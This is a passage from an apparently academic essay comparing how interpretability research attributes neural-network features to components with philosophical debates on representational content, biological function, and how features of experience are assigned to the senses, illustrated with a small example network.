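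Landau and Keren show that the disjunction problem can affect empirical claims too. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that large models become more alike internally because they are all approaching the structure of one reality, citing as evidence that different models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren object that this agreement doesn't determine what any state represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and others, which found that accidental agreement grows with model size and that correcting for it removed much of the reported effect, though some local agreement remained.

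### Current role and selected function

"Function" has two meanings in this debate. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some activity of the whole system. Larry Wright instead defined function by history. On his definition, the function of $X$ is $Z$ if $Z$ results from $X$ being there and $X$ is there because it does $Z$. Millikan and Neander replaced this with more specific definitions based on selection. On these historical definitions, a heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

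Functions defined by selection allow for malfunction. On this view, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, whereas on a strict reading of Cummins it has lost that function because it no longer contributes anything. This is why most theories that try to explain misrepresentation appeal to selection.

Ablation, patching and steering all measure current role. They show what a component does in the finished network, or would do under some intervention, but not why training produced it. Suppose that in the example network, training produced A and D first, and B and C later. Before B existed, $e$ was always 0, so D wrote 2 on the input (1, 1) and was useful. Once B began to copy $d$, D stopped writing anything. It would then be like the wings of an emu, whose ancestors could fly. Some philosophers count only recent selection, and on their view D no longer has a function. But if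 training had switched B off at random, D would have remained useful as a backup and would still have a function. The finished network could be the same in both cases, so no experiment on it could tell them apart.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts one network step by step instead of choosing among many, so it may not count as selection in a strict biological sense. But Dretske and Shea accept learning as a source of functions, and training changes weights because of their effects on performance.

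### What training selected a feature for

Language models learn to predict the next token, yet they also compute features that don't help with that prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting the training gradient into three parts. For a feature in the residual stream at position $i$ and a certain layer, the split is

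$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla\big(L_i - L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\nabla \sum_{j \neq i}\big(L_j - L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\nabla \sum_j L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}.$$

Here $L_j$ is the error in the prediction made at position $j$, and "sg" (stop-gradient) marks the same error with no gradient flowing back through the stream at that layer and position. The direct part comes from the feature's effect on the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on predictions of later tokens, through attention heads that read it from later positions. The shared part bypasses that point in the stream. It arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so weight changes learned at one position also change what the model computes at the others.

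Rofin and colleagues first tested this on small tasks. In one, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated tokens that had often followed the token "A". Knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the model predict a random token, but the model needs this information later. Blocking the pre-cached part, or preventing sharing by using separate weights for the two halves, made the feature harder to detect in the first half. Without the pre-cached part, the models couldn't learn the task.

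Rofin and colleagues then trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello. At any moment, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. To see where the features for these squares came from, they repeated the training run with the same data in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its value in the finished model. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive number means that the part helped produce the feature.

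| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter to the next move, the direct part made no clear difference, and most of the push seems to have come from the shared part. The network represents these squares less well than the others, but better than chance.

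In a small model trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected features for parts of speech. So the model seems to learn simple grammar mostly because it helps predict the next word.

Rofin and colleagues contrast their developmental view with what they call the usual "teleological" view, which explains a feature by its role in the trained model's algorithm. Philosophers use the term in almost the opposite way. A role in the finished algorithm is a function in Cummins's sense, whereas "teleological" theories of content mostly rely on selection history, which is much closer to what Rofin and colleagues study.

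Suppose a feature for square e4 is active at a position where nothing uses it, and is there only because the same weights are useful elsewhere. A theory based purely on current use gives the feature no content at that position. A theory based on selection can give it the same content as everywhere else, just as a heart that never beats still has the function of pumping. One could also call the unused copy a side effect, like the thumping of a heart. Giving it the same content seems better, because training shapes the weights, which are shared across positions.

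Retraining a large model to trace its features this way would take too much compute. So for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed each SAE feature where it was active and divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the next prediction. A high ratio suggests that the pre-cached part matters more. Features related to code and other formal text had extreme ratios, high or low, more often than other features. But the ratio measures a feature's current role, which they use as a proxy for its history. They acknowledge that it applies only to training near the final model, so it can't show why a feature first appeared.

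### From content to component

Even a complete theory of content wouldn't determine which component a feature belongs to. In the example network, $d$ and $e$ both meet Harding's conditions for representing "both inputs are on". Each is 1 exactly when that is true, the network uses both, and setting either to 1 on the input (0, 0) produces an output of 3. They have the same content, but A computed the value in $d$ and B only copied it to $e$.

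Accepting either the consumer theory or the producer theory of content leaves open whether to attribute features by role or by origin. For Millikan, the prey-catching system determines what the frog's signal is about, but the visual system still produces the signal. Someone could accept this and credit a network's feature to the component that computes it. Someone who agrees with Neander about content could credit a feature to the components that read it, perhaps because those are the ones to edit.

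Content matters more when researchers start from a concept and look for the component that computes it. In models that refuse harmful requests, Chu and colleagues found detection heads that attend to harmful words. Suppose these heads write a feature that is also active on a question about the history of the atomic bomb. If the feature represents "harmful word", it is correct here, and the heads are a plausible origin. If researchers are looking for "harmful request", either the feature is wrong on this question or it is not the one they are looking for, and the origin may be a later component that takes the rest of the sentence into account. How researchers resolve the vertical problem can therefore change which component they identify.

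Whether A adds anything also depends on the notion of representation. If carrying information is enough, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together already represent whether both inputs are on, so A adds nothing. On the second notion that Baker and colleagues describe, A adds something by making that information more usable. The test for computing relies on this notion, where "usable" means linear. On the third notion, something must also read $d$ before it represents anything, but A would still be the component that computed it.

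Sometimes no single component has the content. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that gives the same answers as the one that compares pairs. One part, $D_1$, checks whether the first two inputs match, but no other part uses its output. Another part, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs. Making this circuit behave as if the first pair matched requires setting $D_1$ to 1 and replacing the function that $D_2$ computes. Geiger and colleagues argue that the circuit still represents whether the first pair matches, and that all three conditions hold. But the representation is then closer to a possible operation on the circuit than to a value that some part produces, so attribution by origin has nothing to trace.

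Allowing such indirect representations also makes them too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and others that, if one may redescribe a network's internal states in any way, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. One could then find an intermediate value almost anywhere. Most researchers avoid this by looking only for linear features. This restriction is reasonable if later components read linearly, but the justification has to come from how networks work, not from a theory of content.

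## How philosophers assign features of experience to the senses

Philosophers of perception debate what makes a feature of experience belong to one sense and not another. This debate is closer to attribution than theories of content are, since those concern what a state is about. Colour is visual and pitch is auditory, but the flavour of mint is harder to place. Mint has a taste, a smell and a coolness on the roof of the mouth, and its flavour may be something in addition to all three.

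### Grice's criteria

In 1962, the philosopher Paul Grice listed four ways to tell the senses apart: by the properties one perceives, by what the experience is like, by the physical stimulus, and by the organ, which can include the nerves and brain areas behind it. The last two concern where a perception comes from, much like attribution by origin. Macpherson's *Individuating the Senses* applies these criteria to the five familiar senses and then to less familiar ones, such as echolocation in bats.

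| Criterion | Vision | Hearing | Echolocation in bats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties perceived | Colour, and the shape and movement of distant objects | Sounds, their pitch and volume, and where they come from | Size, shape and position of distant objects, perhaps also sounds |
| Character of the experience | Visual | Auditory | Unknown |
| Stimulus | Light | Pressure waves | Pressure waves |
| Organ | Eyes | Ears | Ears |

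Echolocation counts as hearing by its stimulus and organ, but the properties make it look more like vision.

The criteria are also hard to apply to ordinary human perception. Grice imagined a man with a half-crown in one palm and a penny in the other. The half-crown looks larger to him, but the coins feel the same size. A list of the properties he perceives wouldn't show which sense presents the coins as different in size. The character of the experience might show this, but Macpherson notes that people almost always describe that character by saying what the experience is of, which means naming the properties again.

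Sense organs aren't enough to tell the senses apart either. Nudds points out in *The Significance of the Senses* that the skin has at least 15 kinds of receptor. Counting a sense for each kind would split touch into many senses, and grouping the receptors because they all serve touch would be circular.

### Influencing a sense and adding a feature

Even with an agreed list of senses, it can be unclear which features belong to which sense, because the senses affect one another. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone mouthing "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and report hearing "da", even after they learn about the illusion. In the ventriloquism effect, a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy's moving mouth. Vision changes what people hear in both cases, but philosophers usually still count the syllable and the location of the voice as auditory features.

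Flavour might be different. The tongue, the nose and a nerve that senses coolness and heat all contribute to the flavour of mint. If that flavour is more than the sum of their contributions, the senses have together produced a feature that belongs to none of them alone. Philosophers say the senses jointly *constitute* such a feature, whereas in the two illusions vision only *causally* influences hearing.

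Senses can also jointly constitute a new instance of a familiar feature, such as the order of two events. A baseball umpire compares the sight of a runner's foot touching the base with the sound of the ball hitting a glove. One sense is enough to perceive that one event came before another, but perceiving that this sight came before that sound requires both sight and hearing.

To apply the distinction, philosophers need a rule for assigning features to senses. One option is to credit a feature to every sense whose mechanisms help produce it. Wadle, in *Sensory Modalities and Novel Features of Perceptual Experiences*, objects that this would make nearly every feature multisensory, because the senses interact so much. The distinction would then no longer separate the flavour of mint from the ventriloquist's voice. Wadle accepts that scientists can legitimately classify features this way, but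 doing so doesn't answer the philosophers' question. Similarly, if researchers credited a neural network feature to every component that had any effect on it, nearly every feature would belong to many components.

Another option is a removal test, which assigns a feature to a sense if the feature disappears when nothing stimulates that sense's receptors. People hear "da" only when both the recording and the video are present, and without the video they hear "ba". As Wadle points out, the test therefore assigns the syllable to vision as well as hearing. This over-credits vision, just as ablation over-credits components on which an output merely depends.

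Macpherson considers a related test, which counts senses by which parts of an experience someone could have without the rest. The McGurk effect is a problem for this test too. The syllable people hear doesn't divide into an auditory part and a visual part, so the test would count hearing and vision as one sense on that occasion. One could restrict the test to typical cases, but Macpherson acknowledges that interactions between the senses may be typical.

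### O'Callaghan's rule

Casey O'Callaghan instead considers what one sense could produce without the others. In *Senses as Capacities* (2021), he proposes that a feature of an experience belongs to a sense if and only if an experience of that sense alone could have it under equivalent stimulation. Suppose someone smells coffee while hearing the percolator and looking at toast. With only smell working, they would still smell the coffee in the same scene, so the coffee aroma belongs to smell. They presumably wouldn't hear the percolator.

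No single sense could produce the full flavour of mint, so under this rule the flavour doesn't belong to any one sense. O'Callaghan accepts this and holds that some features of experience don't belong to any particular sense.

Wadle argues that an acceptable rule must give an answer for every feature and every sense, agree with clear cases, leave open the worthwhile question of whether any features are like flavour, and rely on how stimuli affect the sensory mechanisms. Wadle then tries a series of revisions. The table shows how O'Callaghan's rule and the first few revisions handle three clear cases, where every answer should be yes.

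| A feature belongs to a sense if that sense alone… | Is pitch only auditory? | Is "da" auditory? | Is the voice's location auditory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| could produce it from the same stimulus | no | yes | yes |
| would produce it from the same stimulus | yes | no | no |
| would produce it from a similar stimulus | yes | yes | no |
| would produce it from some stimulus | yes | yes | no |

"Could" is too permissive. Some deaf musicians tell pitches apart by feeling a vibrating surface. It is at least possible for that experience to have the character of heard pitch, so the first version assigns pitch to touch as well. (O'Callaghan's 2021 paper uses "could" in the general rule and "would" in an example about vision.)

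Which sense a feature belongs to also depends on what counts as part of each sense. People learn to hear how high up a sound's source is by matching the outer ear's effect on the sound wave with where they see the source. The perceived height is auditory if hearing includes this learned match, but otherwise it also required vision. Applying Wadle's revisions therefore requires first specifying the mechanisms of each sense.

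Changing "could" to "would" solves the problem with pitch, but the McGurk syllable then no longer counts as auditory, because hearing alone would produce "ba" from that recording. Allowing a similar stimulus fixes this, since a recording of "da" is close enough. But vision also makes a sound's location more precise than hearing could make it from any stimulus, so the location still doesn't count as auditory.

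Because the rule counts similar stimuli, it can also attribute too much to a sense. Suppose someone feels that a wall is rough but sees it as flat and speckled. The wall would have looked rough in slightly different lighting, so the rule attributes the information about roughness to vision, although only touch supplied it. Wadle sets this problem aside and from then on applies the rule only to the character of experiences.

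The next revision also assigns a feature to a sense if that sense alone could produce a different feature of the same kind. Hearing alone would give the voice a vaguer location, so the precise location now counts as auditory. Wadle's counterexample is an alien whose hearing produces the taste of a soft drink for certain names. "Joan" tastes of root beer, but "June" has no taste. Suppose she is drinking coffee when someone says "June". Because the similar sound "Joan" would have produced a taste, the rule assigns the taste of coffee to hearing, even though hearing played no part in producing it.

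Wadle's last version excludes this case by taking into account where the information came from. It attributes a feature to a sense if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the sense would produce that feature alone from a similar stimulus, and information in that sense helped to determine the actual feature. The second is that the sense would alone produce a feature of the same kind, and it used information from another sense to determine this one. Hearing takes the precise location of the ventriloquist's voice from vision and applies it to a sound, so the location is auditory. The taste of coffee involves no such transfer of information.

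Wadle still rejects this version, because applying it requires knowing how information flows through all the senses and where it becomes conscious. Anyone who knew that could already explain every feature of the experience, so classifying a feature as auditory or as belonging to no sense would add nothing. Taste supports this by showing that features can emerge from combined mechanisms within one sense as well as across several. One receptor on the tongue produces no taste on its own, but together with others it adds a quality that people describe as heartiness. Wadle concludes that explanations of experience should refer to specific mechanisms and not to the five senses.

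### Replies and pluralist views

The failure of these rules doesn't prove that no rule can work, though Wadle thinks they cover the plausible options. The last version also faces a different kind of objection from the earlier ones. It seems to get the clear cases right, and the objection is only that its answers add nothing to an explanation.

Wadle allows that the familiar senses may still be useful outside explanations of experience. O'Callaghan's 2021 paper isn't a reply to Wadle, but it gives an example. If we learn that Edith saw a Rubik's Cube, and not just that she perceived it, we can infer that she probably knows the pattern of its colours but not its weight.

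O'Callaghan also proposes that a sense is a group of capacities that people exercise by extracting a certain kind of information from a certain medium, such as light or pressure waves. The height of a sound would then presumably be auditory, because the information is in the sound wave, however the listener learned to use it. Flavour doesn't require a sense of its own, because people perceive it by using several senses together. It's less clear how to classify the ventriloquist's voice, because the precise location where people hear it depends on information from light.

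Pluralists think there is more than one good way to classify the senses. Macpherson treats Grice's four criteria as dimensions of a space, with a position for every actual and possible sense. Human vision would be closer to bee vision, which extends into the ultraviolet, than to echolocation. She thinks that once we have plotted these positions, we should stop asking whether two neighbouring senses are really the same. She also thinks it reasonable to say that a separate flavour sense operates when taste and smell work together, which O'Callaghan denies.

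For a neural network, the equivalent would be to list a feature's origin, readers and effects without choosing an owner.

### When a brain area gets new input

Grice's organ criterion can include the brain areas that receive an organ's input, but an area can start to receive input from a different organ. *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (Hurley and Noë, 2003) asks whether the resulting experience follows the area's old role (*cortical dominance*) or its new input (*cortical deference*), and finds evidence of both.

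Phantom limbs are an example of dominance, in which a brain area receives new input but continues to produce the old kind of experience. After someone loses part of an arm, signals from the face can spread into the neighboring brain area that used to receive signals from the arm. When an experimenter strokes their face, many amputees feel a touch on the missing arm as well as on the face.

Braille reading is an example of deference. The visual cortex of people blind from an early age is active when they read Braille. When researchers briefly disrupted it with a magnetic pulse, these readers made mistakes and reported missing or extra dots. The same kind of pulse disrupts sighted people's vision but did not affect their sense of touch. Hurley and Noë conclude that activity in the visual cortex has become tactile for the blind readers. The experiment shows only that these readers' sense of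 touch depends on the visual cortex, so the tactile experience could still arise elsewhere.

In another example, researchers redirected nerves from the eye to the auditory cortex on one side of the brain in newborn ferrets. They used the other side to teach the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. When they later showed lights only to the rewired side, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights. This suggests that the auditory cortex had taken on a visual role, but the philosopher Ned Block doubted that the ferrets' responses show what they experienced.

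The rewiring also changed the auditory cortex, which developed groups of cells that respond to the orientation of lines, like those in the visual cortex. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (The Bounds of Cognition, 2010) uses this against Noë's later claim that the ferrets show experience changing while the neural activity behind it stays the same. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of new input from the effect of new local circuits.

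Hurley and Noë suggest that experience depends on how stimulation changes as a person moves. This would explain why a brain area that receives input from a new sense sometimes produces that sense's kind of experience and sometimes keeps producing its usual kind. Their best example is a device that turns a camera's picture into vibrations on a blind person's back. After practice, users report perceiving objects at a distance in front of them, but only if they control the camera. If someone else moves it, they feel only vibrations. The signals still travel from the skin to the same brain area as before, so neither the receptors nor the area explains the change.

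Philosophers still disagree about which sense people use when they perceive with the device. O'Callaghan counts this perception as a form of vision because it extracts information from light, while Macpherson considers it partly like vision, partly like touch and partly unique.

The movement hypothesis also predicts that amputees who stroke their own face while watching in a mirror will stop feeling the touch on the missing arm. Hurley and Noë propose this experiment but report no result. They admit they have no worked-out explanation for synaesthesia, in which, for example, spoken words produce colours. Synaesthesia seems to be a case of dominance, because the words activate a colour area of the visual cortex.

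### The rules applied to the example network

These rules are for human perception. Applying them to the example network is only an analogy, and these philosophers don't draw it themselves. In this analogy, each component stands for a sense and the input (1, 1) stands for the stimulus. "That sense alone" means a run with all the other components set to zero, and the removal test means a run with one component set to zero. The last rule is Wadle's final version.

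| Rule | The 1 on $d$ | The 1 on $e$ | The 3 on $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | A | A and B | A, B and C |
| O'Callaghan's rule | A | neither A nor B | no component |
| Transferred information | A | B | C |

A alone writes 1 to $d$, so on O'Callaghan's rule the feature on $d$ belongs to A. The copy on $e$ belongs to no component, because $e$ stays at 0 with A alone, and also with B alone, which then has nothing to copy. The rule therefore classes the copy with the flavour of mint, as something that A and B can produce only together. This is misleading, because B adds nothing to what A computed.

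One of Wadle's revisions allows any stimulus. Under it, the copy belongs to B, because if someone sets $d$ to 1 by hand, B alone writes 1 to $e$. But if someone sets $d$ to 1.25 and leaves $e$ at 0, D alone writes $4 \times 0.75 = 3$ to $o$. The revision would therefore wrongly give D a share of the credit for the output on (1, 1), although D writes nothing on that input.

Wadle's final version attributes the copy to B, because B takes information from A and uses it to set $e$. It also identifies A as the source of that information, so it comes close to the distinction between computing and copying. Wadle's objection applies here too, because knowing what A, B and C each do already explains the output.

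Changing B so that it copies $x_1$ instead of $d$ would be a counterpart to rewiring. On the input (1, 0), B then writes 1 to $e$ and C writes 3, as if both inputs were on. This corresponds to dominance, because C responds to the new signal according to B's old role, and must do so as long as its weights stay fixed. Deference would require further training that changes C or the components after it.

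The analogy fails in two important respects. First, debates about the senses start from a familiar list of senses, each with its own receptors, but networks have no such list, so which component gets a feature depends on how the researcher divides the network. If A and B counted as one component, that component alone would produce the copy on $e$, and O'Callaghan's rule would credit it. Second, the senses receive their stimuli in parallel, whereas B and C depend entirely on earlier components, so a test that runs them alone cannot attribute any features to them.

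The analogy also doesn't assume that the network has any experience. People can report that they heard "da" and didn't see it, and Wadle counts it against a rule if the rule contradicts such reports. There is no comparable report about whether the value on $e$ belongs to A or to B.
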